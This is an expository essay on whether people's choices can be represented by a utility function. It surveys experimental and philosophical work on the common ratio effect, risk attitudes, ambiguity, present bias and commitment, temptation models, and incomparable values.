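The common ratio effect appears in most experiments that test for it, but the share depends on the criterion used. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collected 143 versions of the experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. It found the effect in 59.4 percent of the versions, no effect in 30.1 percent and the reverse effect in 10.5 percent. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports evidence consistent with the effect in 78 percent of the same 143 versions. That looser count seems to include any version in which A was more popular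 than C.

The tally depended heavily on which designs experimenters chose. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the pattern more often when the second choice cut the chances of winning more sharply and when the middle prize was close to the top one. It was also about 21 percentage points more likely when participants saw simple probabilities than when they saw two-stage lotteries or frequencies. Large hypothetical prizes made the pattern more likely, while large real ones seemed to make it less likely.

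More seriously, random choice can produce the effect in people whose preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 2 units of utility and, under the common model of random choice, takes A 88 percent of the time. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the utility gap by four, to 0.5 units, so the person takes C over D only 62 percent of the time. If we ask each question once, the person will choose A and D 33 percent of the time, and B and C only 7 percent of the time. The "weak test", which compares the share of people who choose A with the share who choose C, would count this as a violation of independence. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) similarly showed in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that noise in people's tastes, combined with noise in their responses, can make expected utility preferences look like distorted probability weights.

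McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. In terms of the example above, a participant first names the sure sum that they consider exactly as good as an 80 percent chance of 4,000. They then name the sum for which a 25 percent chance is as good as a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Under expected utility the two sums should be the same, while someone with a genuine common ratio preference should name a larger sum the second time. The 900 online participants showed no systematic tendency to do so. They also made paired choices, which showed how noise could produce the effect in people without the underlying preference.

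Echenique and Tserenjigmid first object to the assumption that noise adds an unrelated error to each gamble. Under that assumption, a person's ranking at any given moment almost never satisfies independence. If the person's liking for the prizes varies instead, every momentary ranking can satisfy expected utility. In that case, cutting the chances of winning doesn't change how often the person takes the safer option, so the weak test is fair.

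They also argue that noise distorts average valuations. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money. An 80 percent chance of $100 gives them 8 units of utility, the same as $64 for certain. If noise adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability, they will name $49 or $81, which averages $65. In the second question, the chances of winning are a quarter as large, so the same noise has four times the effect. They will name $16 or $144, which averages $80. This person satisfies expected utility but appears to have a common ratio preference. This bias creates an effect, and McGranaghan and colleagues found none in 2024, so the objection weakens their result less than it might seem. Noise could hide a real effect in this way only if the first question were much noisier than the second. Counting how many people name a larger sum the second time avoids the problem with averages, but Echenique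 and Tserenjigmid show that this count can also mislead if a person's errors in the two questions are related.

Their alternative is a "strong test", in which expected utility fails only if most choices favour A in the first problem and D in the second, or B in the first and C in the second. The person who takes A 88 percent of the time and C 62 percent of the time therefore passes. By this standard, 41 percent of the 143 versions show the common ratio effect and 7 percent show its reverse. In the 2024 experiment, however, the effect and its reverse each occur in 10 percent of the versions.

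The strong test is safer than the weak one for a single person, but most of these data come from groups. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefer A to B by 2 units and the rest prefer B to A by 6. If everyone satisfies expected utility, with the same noise as before, the group will choose A 53 percent of the time and C only 45 percent. The group then fails the strong test even though none of its members has a common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that group data are informative only to the extent that people share preferences.

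Noise of this kind can't explain every result, though. Someone who prefers A will take C at least half the time, and someone who prefers B will take C at least as often as A. So neither a person nor a group can choose A more than twice as often as C. Kahneman and Tversky's figures, 80 percent for A and 35 percent for C, exceed that limit, but with 95 respondents the excess could be due to chance. The averages for the 143 versions, 67 percent and 48 percent, are well within it.

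The rate in the 2024 experiment may have been low because its prizes and probabilities covered a wider range, and the effect can appear only where the two options are close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what someone who follows prospect theory would choose in 3,645 versions of the problem, and the effect appeared in only 10.5 percent of them. But in all the other versions the choices fitted expected utility, so prospect theory doesn't explain why the reverse effect was as frequent as the standard one.

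The two sides have moved closer since. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 people with 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic probabilities, they found both the common ratio effect and the Allais paradox, even in valuations. The common ratio effect weakened with smaller cuts in the chances of winning and disappeared with the smallest cuts. Across much of the range tested, people showed the reverse of the Allais pattern.

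Participants also tended to prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone. They might prefer $27 for certain to a 90 percent chance of $35, but like a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $27 and a 9 percent chance of $35 better than either. That gamble is a mixture of the other two, so independence requires it to rank between them. Expected utility can't explain this combination of results, and neither can prospect theory or its main rivals. The evidence now suggests that people really do violate independence, strongly near the textbook examples and weakly or in the opposite direction elsewhere. *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons* (Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2026) describes a registered study that will collect valuations and choices over a still wider range of gambles.

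### Small gambles and large ones

Expected utility theory explains caution about money by diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation fails for small gambles. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth. If they maximise expected utility over total wealth and have diminishing marginal utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

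This follows from comparing the next $110 the person could gain with the last $110 they already have. Turning down the gamble means the next $110 adds less utility than the last $100. Because marginal utility diminishes, the last $100 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the last $110. So each further $110 adds less than 10/11 as much utility as the $110 before it.

If the last $110 is worth 1 unit of utility, the next $110 is worth less than 0.91, the one after that less than 0.83, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains adds up to less than 10 units. Losing the first $110 takes away 1 unit, losing the second more than 1.1, and losing the third more than 1.21. Nine such losses, or $990, take away more than 13.5 units, which is more than any prize could add.

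Many people would refuse the small gamble, but almost everyone would risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning $1 billion. Defenders of expected utility can reply that nobody refuses the small gamble at every level of wealth. If the argument assumes only that a person refuses it over a limited range of wealth, the consequences are less extreme but still implausible.

Another reply is that the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. If outcomes are gains and losses, as in prospect theory, a person's refusal to risk $100 today is weak evidence of how they would value money if they were thousands of dollars richer. With prospect theory's 1992 value function, and leaving probability weights aside, a person turns down the small gamble because a $100 loss counts more than twice as much as a $100 gain, but will risk $1,000 if the possible gain is more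 than about $2,500. Someone who values outcomes as gains and losses can still have a utility function, but it can't depend only on how much money they end up with.

### When nobody knows the odds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to cases in which people don't know the probabilities. He showed that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if they assigned their own probability to every event and maximised expected utility.

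Daniel Ellsberg challenged this theory in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person first chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. They then choose between a bet that pays $100 on either red or yellow and one that pays $100 on either black or yellow. Many people choose red first and black or yellow second, so that both times they know their chance of winning.

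No single set of probabilities fits these preferences. Preferring red to black means the person gives black a probability below one third, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means they consider black more likely than red, and so give it a probability above one third. The utility of money makes no difference, because all four bets have the same prize.

As with the common ratio effect, people may still be ranking the options consistently. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a person considers several possible sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set under which it does worst. If every mix of black and yellow is possible, the worst-case chance of winning is one third for a bet on red, zero for black, one third for red or yellow, and two thirds for black or yellow. This rule produces the choices in Ellsberg's example and assigns every bet a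 single number.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) examined how well such theories fit people's budget choices. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 154 participants repeatedly divided money between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known one-third chance of paying out, but participants didn't know how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. Putting equal amounts into those two accounts removed exposure to the unknown odds. The economists calculated a CCEI for utility maximisation in general and similar scores for more demanding theories.

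Only 20 of the 154 participants passed GARP perfectly, and nobody fitted expected utility perfectly. But in a twin experiment where participants knew all three probabilities, the scores for utility maximisation and for expected utility were very similar. Unknown odds therefore made people no less coherent, although other theories could improve more on expected utility's fit when the odds were unknown. In that case, 28.6 percent of participants scored above 0.9 for expected utility, while 68.2 percent did so for a broad class of rankings that allow several sets of probabilities.

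Dembo and colleagues also compared two specific alternatives. In the first, which generalises Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the person weighs the worst case against the best. In the second, the person treats all three accounts as equally likely but needn't average utilities. The first fitted 42.9 percent of participants better and the second 44.8 percent. Using whichever was better for each person raised scores by only 0.038 on average compared with expected utility. Aversion to unknown odds was mild on average, so the tendency shown by Ellsberg's problem is real but doesn't dominate everybody's choices.

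### Attitudes to risk or trouble with arithmetic?

Most economists who use prospect theory treat its weights and values as part of a person's attitude to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether they instead come from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. He asked participants to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of that lottery pays 10 percent of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but its description is as complicated as the lottery's. Since the mirror involves no risk, attitudes to risk can't affect its value, and any answer other than $2.50 is a mistake.

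Participants valued lotteries and mirrors in nearly the same way. With mirrors, they appeared to overweight small probabilities and dislike losses, even though there were no probabilities and they couldn't lose anything. The people who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that theories such as prospect theory describe comes from mistakes that complexity causes.

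Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. They found that the match came from the 75 percent of participants who had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Those participants chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies had. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that among the other 25 percent, the pattern in mirrors disappears in the median but remains in the mean. He considers the median a poor summary of these data. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, announced a further comment that July. According to its abstract, the method Oprea used to elicit values fails a test of whether it leads people to report their values accurately.

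A minority who remained confused could pull the mean away from the correct answer without moving the median, so the experiment gives weak support to the claim that complexity accounts for most people's attitudes to risk. Finding the same errors in mirrors also would not prove that the weights play no part in real gambles, because a person who misjudges "10 percent of $25" with or without risk may still rank lotteries by a stable formula.

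If complexity is a large part of the explanation, though, people's rankings should shift when they see the same gamble described in a simpler way. The common ratio problem offers some evidence that they do. Most people chose the 20 percent chance of 4,000 when they saw the overall odds, but the 3,000 when they saw the two stages.

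## What do changed plans and precommitment show?

A person's ranking can also shift as time passes, even if they learn nothing new, which is called time inconsistency. For example, someone plans on Sunday to start a report on Monday, but on Monday would rather start on Tuesday. Some people expect this and practise precommitment, which means restricting or penalising their own later choices in advance. They delete an app, lock up their savings or promise a friend money if they miss a deadline. This looks odd in someone with a utility function, because a person who always picks the option with the highest utility loses nothing by having extra options, and so has no reason to remove one.

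### How discounting can reverse a preference

The standard model of choice over time adds up the utility a person expects in each period, giving later periods less weight. Under exponential discounting, each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1. At time t, the person values a series of outcomes at

Uₜ = u(xₜ) + δ·u(xₜ₊₁) + δ²·u(xₜ₊₂) + …

Suppose δ is 0.8 per week and utility is proportional to money. The person takes 100 today over 120 next week, because 120 next week is worth only 96 to them today. If we push both payments back by ten weeks, the payments are worth 10.7 and 10.3 today, and the person still prefers the 100. The extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion, so someone who discounts exponentially never changes a plan just because the date has come closer.

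Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weights depend on the delay but don't shrink at a constant rate, people will want to depart from their own earlier plans. They can respond by binding themselves to the original plan, or by choosing the best plan among those they will actually carry out. People had noticed such self-binding before Strotz. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie mentions Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people often bought coal or alcohol in small amounts, although buying more at once would have been cheaper. Ainslie credits Strotz as the first theorist to trace the need for commitment to the way people discount delayed rewards.

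The most widely used alternative is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds one more factor, β, to everything that isn't immediate:

Uₜ = u(xₜ) + β·[δ·u(xₜ₊₁) + δ²·u(xₜ₊₂) + …]

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this formula in 1968 to study saving across generations, and in 1997 the economist David Laibson applied it to one person's saving over a lifetime. If β is below 1, the person is present-biased. With β at 0.7 and no other discounting (δ = 1), today's values are:

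| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 today or 120 next week | 100 | 84 |
| 100 in ten weeks or 120 in eleven | 70 | 84 |

The person takes the 100 today rather than wait for the 120, but plans to wait when offered the same choice in ten weeks. When the ten weeks have passed, the person takes the 100 again. On any one day, this person can rank all the options completely and transitively, so a utility function represents their preferences that day. But no single function over dated payments represents their preferences on both days.

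Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee such reversals and naive if they expect to stick to the plan. A sophisticated person would like to lock in the 120 now. Laibson argued in 1997 that sophisticated people might hold their wealth in forms that are hard to spend, such as a house or a pension. Naive people see no need to commit themselves and, other things being equal, prefer to keep their freedom to choose later.

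Plans about risk can change too, as Shefrin (2025) notes. In the two-stage version of the common ratio problem, someone might plan to gamble if they reach the second stage, but take the sure 3,000 once they get there.

### Do people change their plans?

An ordinary change of circumstances can look like inconsistency. Suppose a tenant takes 100 today over 120 next week because the rent is due tomorrow, but prefers 120 in eleven weeks to 100 in ten because no rent will be due then. The present-biased person gave the same answers. But ten weeks later the tenant still prefers to wait for the 120, so no plan has changed.

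Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to run together:

- Time consistency: the person ranks two dated payments the same way whenever we ask.
- Stationarity: on any one day, pushing both payments back by the same delay doesn't change which the person prefers.
- Time invariance: the person's attitude to a given wait is the same on different days.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The tenant's preferences violate stationarity and time invariance but are time consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement on preferences, but stationarity has none.

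To find out which property fails, a researcher has to question the same people on different dates. Halevy did this and found that at least half of his participants were time consistent, although a quarter of those violated stationarity, as the tenant does. About half of the inconsistent participants had stationary preferences. Present bias can't explain why these people changed their minds, because a present-biased person violates stationarity. Either their attitude to waiting changed between the dates or they answered partly at random. So at most about a quarter of all participants changed their minds in the way the quasi-hyperbolic formula predicts.

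Halevy's participants chose between sums of money, which are a poor test of impatience because people can save money they receive today, or spend other money while they wait for a later payment. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger therefore used work as well as money in *Working over Time* (2015). Students at Berkeley divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. They decided once in advance and again on the first of the two dates. The second time, they assigned about 9 percent less work to that day than they had planned. The estimated present-bias factor was about 0.9 for work, compared with 0.97 for money. So plans about unpleasant work shifted in the predicted direction, but much less than a factor of 0.7 would imply.

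Other researchers have often used the same method, called a "convex time budget", in which participants divide a budget between a sooner and a later date at various exchange rates, much as people in the budget experiments divided points between two accounts. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles and found that people were present-biased on average. The estimates varied widely, mainly according to whether the reward was money. They also found signs that researchers had selectively reported results in favour of present bias, and correcting for this reduced the difference between money and other rewards.

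Part of the remaining variation comes from what experimenters count as "now". Many pay even the soonest money after a short delay, so that collecting it is no easier than collecting the later payment. *How Soon is Now?*, a laboratory experiment with 494 people in Kenya, compared payments made right after the session with payments made at the end of the same business day. It found present bias for money only when the payment was immediate. Experimenters also usually pick one of a participant's decisions at random to carry out, so no single decision is sure to take effect. When Reddinger (2025) had workers make a decision that was certain to be carried out, involving 30 to 50 minutes of tasks, present bias was far greater. Standard designs may therefore understate how much people's plans change when a temptation is both immediate and certain.

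People also change their plans outside the laboratory. In a 2020 paper, Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger studied two grocery delivery programmes in which customers ordered food in advance and could exchange items on delivery. Many customers exchanged items, and their choices on delivery differed substantially from their advance choices. They knew what they had ordered and when it would arrive, so new information is a less likely explanation for these changes than it would be for a cancelled holiday.

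### Who pays to restrict their own choices?

If people know their plans will change, some should want to bind themselves in advance. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a savings account that locked up deposits until a date or an amount the client chose. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 people (28.4 percent) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more patience about distant trade-offs than about immediate ones were significantly more likely to open one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

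*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher penalty. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers offered the account signed up. But everyone offered it, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test after six months, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer affected only the people who signed up, it must have raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

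Of those who signed up, 66 percent still kept smoking and lost their savings, as Hofmann notes in *When commitment fails*, warning against judging such contracts by their average effect. Hofmann, who later published under the name John, found the same problem in an experiment with 913 low-income people in the Philippines (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). The experiment tested an account in which clients agreed to deposit regular instalments and set their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised average bank savings considerably, but 55 percent of the clients who took the account defaulted and paid the penalty.

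John's explanation is that the chosen penalties were too small. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that a client with a β of 0.7 can spend 100 today or deposit it and have 120 later. Depositing is worth 84 to them on the day, so only an immediate penalty above 16 will stop them spending. If they believe their β is 0.8, they expect depositing to be worth 96, so they think a penalty of 10 is more than enough. On the day, they spend the money and lose 10 as well. As this explanation predicts, John found that people who seemed to understand their own inconsistency were less likely to open the account and less likely to default, and that they chose larger penalties.

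*Who Chooses Commitment?*, a 2022 paper by Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, further weakens the case for treating precommitment as self-knowledge. It describes an experiment in which 1,248 gym members could take $80 outright or choose to receive it only if they visited the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Members could only lose money by choosing the condition, but it makes sense for people who want to push themselves to exercise. Many members chose it, and it did increase their visits. But the researchers also offered a contract that paid only if the member visited the gym *less* often than a given number of times. About half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less.

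A few people may have good reasons to limit their visits, such as an injury or an approaching exam, but nobody has a good reason to commit to both more visits and fewer. Carrera and her colleagues attribute much of the demand to noise in how people value the contracts and to mistaken beliefs about self-control. Take-up was hardly related to their measures of actual or perceived time inconsistency, and telling members how much people overestimate their future visits made them want the contracts less. One would expect the opposite if buyers were mostly people who understood their own weakness.

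The evidence is mixed on whether the people whose plans change most are the ones who choose to commit. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, students whose plans had shifted more were more likely to accept a device that would hold them to their earlier decision. In the grocery programmes, about half of the customers chose to commit to their advance orders, but they tended to be the ones who had changed their orders least.

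Demand for financial products is harder to interpret because a restriction often comes with other benefits. Afzal, d'Adda and colleagues (2024), in *Demand for Commitment in Credit and Saving Contracts*, offered loans and savings plans to the same microfinance clients in Pakistan and found substantial demand for fixed instalments in both. On average, clients showed little demand for added reminders, penalties for a missed instalment or an option to postpone one. A client may like a fixed schedule because it enforces discipline, produces a useful lump sum, or provides an excuse when relatives ask for money.

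### Why do so few people buy commitments?

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that there is barely a market for restrictions on one's own choices, though there should be one if present bias is common and people partly understand it. He counts only "pure" commitments, which restrict a person's choices without offering a tax break or an advantage over other members of the household. In most experiments only a minority accept them, and people rarely pay much. The students in the Berkeley experiment wanted their device when it was free but not when they had to pay for it. Outside experiments, Laibson finds very few commitment products that behavioural economists or their students did not help to create. Economists did help create stickK, a website where people stake money on meeting a goal.

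His answer is that commitments often aren't worth having, even for people who know they are present-biased. He models a person who has one task to finish, such as the paperwork for a pension plan. How hard the task is to do on a given day depends on how busy the person is, which they learn only that morning. Each day of delay also loses them a fixed amount. A deadline would stop them from procrastinating, but it would also force them to do the task even on a busy day.

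In Laibson's main example, the task costs anything from $0 to $40 with equal likelihood, each day of delay costs $5, and β is 0.7. We can work out the expected total from his model:

| | Does the task when it costs less than | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | $20 | $15 |
| Present bias, no deadline | about $14.70 | about $16 |
| Must do the task on the first day | any cost | $20 |

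Procrastination costs this person only about a dollar, and the deadline would cost them four dollars more. They know they are inconsistent but still prefer not to have the deadline.

The person wants a free deadline if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. Above $37, they do the task at once without a deadline. If they underestimate their own bias and believe β is 0.85, the range narrows to between about $15 and $27. With costs this uncertain, the deadline saves them at most about $2, whatever the cost of delay, so they would never pay $5 for it, Laibson's rough guess at what a contract would cost in money and trouble.

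This model covers one kind of task, and Laibson leaves open whether commitments are worth more in other realistic settings. A smoker, for example, risks far more than a dollar by putting off quitting. But the model predicts that cheap commitments should sometimes succeed where expensive ones fail. Acland and Chow, in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered players of an online game tools for limiting their play. About 25 percent of players used them, and half of those players used them at least about 60 percent of the time.

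Some people also give up money to keep a choice open. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could lock in a voucher that protected their privacy, or decide later, when a more valuable voucher that exposed their data might tempt them. Ten percent locked in the voucher when doing so meant giving up money, and 14.4 percent kept the choice open when that meant giving up money. Asking only about commitment would have missed the second group, whose behaviour fits Laibson's argument that people value the freedom to decide later.

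People can also end up with restrictions they didn't seek. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that even naive people may choose organisations whose members have done well in the past. If those organisations succeed partly because they impose deadlines or compulsory saving, naive members benefit from a commitment they would never have bought separately. Low sales of commitment contracts are therefore weak evidence that people have stable rankings, just as high sales in a gym are weak evidence that they don't.

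### Three readings of someone who pays to be bound

A smoker might deposit money that she will lose if she smokes. At least three accounts of her preferences fit this behaviour, and they have different implications for whether she has a utility function.

On the impulse reading, she still ranks not smoking above smoking when she lights a cigarette. The craving interferes with acting on that ranking, as exhaustion or a slip of the hand might. Her values could fit one utility function even though her choices don't, and the deposit helps her act on those values.

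On the two-rankings reading, she prefers to abstain when she makes the deposit and prefers to smoke when the craving comes. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting builds in this reading. She has a utility function at each moment but no single one across time, so her earlier and later selves can be compared to two people bargaining. The deposit lets her act on her current ranking, which she knows will change.

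On the third reading, she has one ranking throughout, but it covers sets of options as well as single options. She would rather spend the evening without cigarettes in the house than spend it resisting them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turn this idea into a utility function. A person first chooses a set of options A, such as a menu, and later picks something from it. The value of the set is

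U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is how good x would be if it were the only option, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u(x) + v(x). The cost of self-control is the highest v(x) among the available options minus the v(x) of the option they pick.

Suppose fruit has u = 5 and v = 0, while cake has u = 2 and v = 2. A menu with only fruit is worth 5, and a menu with only cake is worth 2. If both are available, the person eats fruit, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2. But they have to resist the cake, so the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. They would pay to have the cake taken off the menu even though they aren't going to eat it. If the cake's temptation value v were 4, they would eat it, because 2 + 4 is more than 5, and the menu with both would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone.

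In both cases, the person pays to remove an option but still has a complete and transitive ranking of menus. The puzzle arose from assuming that eating fruit is the same outcome whether or not there is cake on the table. Gul and Pesendorfer treat these as different outcomes because resisting cake is unpleasant.

The theory also rules out some behaviour, because it requires that a combination of two menus rank no higher than the better menu and no lower than the worse one, a condition called set betweenness. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose someone will crave either cake or crisps tonight, but doesn't know which. With fruit and cake available, they give in only if they crave cake, and with fruit and crisps, only if they crave crisps. With all three available, they are certain to give in,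 so the combined menu is worse than either of the others. Dekel and colleagues therefore propose weaker conditions, including that every menu has at least one item the person would be willing to commit to. The weaker theory covers more cases but is harder to refute.

### Which observations would separate them?

Paying for a restriction doesn't show which of these readings is right, because all three predict it. A change of plan doesn't show which is right either. Regret afterwards isn't much better evidence, because a smoker whose ranking changes with her cravings will disapprove of last night's cigarette once the craving has passed, just as she would if she had disapproved of it all along.

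A better test is whether people pay to remove an option they are sure they would turn down. On the impulse and two-rankings readings, they have no reason to pay, because the option wouldn't change what they do. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, they have a reason, because removing the option spares them the effort of resisting it. The researcher must also check what people expect to do, because someone who thinks they have an even chance of eating the cake will prefer fruit alone to the full menu, and the full menu to cake alone, on any of the three readings.

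Séverine Toussaert ran this test in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018). Her participants had to do a tedious task and were tempted to stop and read a story. She asked them to rank having the story available against not having it. A random mechanism decided which they got, so some people who wanted the story removed had to face it anyway. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for people who resist temptation but would rather not face it. When the story was available, nearly all of them resisted it, as they had expected. So a sizeable minority seem to be worse off when tempted, even if they resist, at least in a mild laboratory case. The result doesn't explain people who give in, such as the two thirds of depositors in the Philippines who kept smoking.

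Those people's choices at the moment of temptation could show whether their ranking has changed or they are struggling against an impulse. If their ranking has changed, they would pay to cancel the restriction and refuse any new one that takes effect immediately. Someone struggling against an impulse would welcome immediate help, like a person who asks a friend to take the crisps away while still eating them. Researchers could test this by offering people, at that moment, both a way out of the contract and a stricter contract that starts at once. The commitment experiments described here mostly asked people in advance, when the impulse and two-rankings readings predict the same choices.

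Fitting a model to ordinary behaviour can't easily replace such tests. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that even when people discount quasi-hyperbolically and foresee their own reversals, more than one pair of β and δ can fit the same choices. The number of pairs depends on how many choice periods or states the data cover, and the method needs assumptions about utility even to narrow the pairs to that number.

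The ranking of menus may itself be unstable. In a preregistered experiment with 1,229 people, Dykstra (2024), in *Patience Across Payday*, offered participants a way to bind themselves to being patient with money. Those who decided eight days before payday, when they were shortest of money, were 34 percent more likely to accept than those who decided one day after payday. Similarly, no single ranking of contracts explains the choices of the gym members who signed up both to exercise more and to exercise less. Gul and Pesendorfer's model could accommodate the payday result by treating a restriction chosen when money is short as a different outcome from the same restriction chosen when it is not. But as with fruit and cake, this distinction would need a justification, such as independent evidence that being short of money makes temptation harder to resist.

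## Can all of a person's values be ranked against each other?

Most of the experiments described so far required participants to buy a basket, pick a gamble or name a price, so they all produced some ranking, even if it changed later. But a person may understand two options and still have no ranking of them. Their preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them, however consistent their other answers are.

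### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Yet if the law firm offered $500 more a year, the legal career would be better than before but still wouldn't seem better than the career in music.

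The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the general form of this small-improvement argument:

- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

No set of numbers can reproduce these judgments. If law and music both scored 10, the improved legal career would score more than 10 and so rank above music.

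Raz's argument is about which career is better, whereas a utility function represents what a person prefers. Someone could think that neither career is better and still prefer music. But if a person's preferences follow their judgments of value, those preferences won't rank the two careers either. An older version of the argument, which R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, is about preferences themselves.

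The argument doesn't depend on whether the two careers have a common unit of value. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang recommends calling values incommensurable when no common unit measures both, and options incomparable when they can't be ranked at all. A person may be sure that fairness matters more than pleasure in some decision without being able to say how many times more. An ordinal utility function requires only a ranking, so it can exist without a common unit but not when options are incomparable.

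### Four explanations of the two careers

Donald Regan holds that for any two well-described options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. On his view, people who can't rank the careers don't know enough. This is plausible for careers, since nobody can be sure how they will feel about one after thirty years. But Chang points out that the same pattern occurs when there is little left to learn. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that one of the drinks tasted better to this person without their knowing.

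Raz's own explanation is that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang objects that incomparability can't explain why extreme cases are easy to judge. Mozart, for example, was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two things incomparable if they were comparable before. If that is right, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, even though neither of the two seems more creative and their talents are too different to be equal.

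Chang concludes that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The main objection is that her argument resembles the ancient puzzle about baldness, in which one extra hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, but enough extra hairs do. Similarly, a series of small improvements might lead from comparable pairs to incomparable ones with no obvious step where the change happens.

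John Broome thinks the comparison is vague. If we compare one career in music with a range of possible legal careers, ordered from worst to best, the worst are clearly worse than music, the best are clearly better, and in a zone in between neither is better. If the upper edge of this zone is blurred, some legal careers there are borderline cases of being better than music. For those careers, it is false that music is better, but not false that law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that it is then true that law is better, so these careers are not borderline. The edge can therefore have borderline cases only if the whole zone consists of them. Broome assumes that "better" is vague, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague, leaving no room for incomparability.

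Critics have produced many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. For example, suppose Ana and Ben own copies of the same ten books, and Ana also owns a pamphlet that is a borderline case of a book. It is false that Ben owns more books and not false that Ana does, but it isn't true that Ana does. The vagueness view can survive without the principle, because everyone already accepts that some comparisons are vague, and a theory that needs nothing else is simpler. A harder problem for the view is that difficult choices seem to differ from ordinary borderline cases. If we stipulate where baldness ends, nothing important is left to discuss about whether a borderline case counts as bald. But someone who settled a choice between careers by stipulating what "better" means would probably still wonder which career to choose.

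For a person whose preferences follow their judgments of value, the four explanations have different consequences:

| Explanation | How law and music compare | What becomes of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the person can't tell which | One exists, but the person doesn't fully know it |
| Incomparability | Neither is better and they are not equal | No single function fits |
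| Parity | They are on a par | No single function fits, because two numbers can only be greater, smaller or equal |
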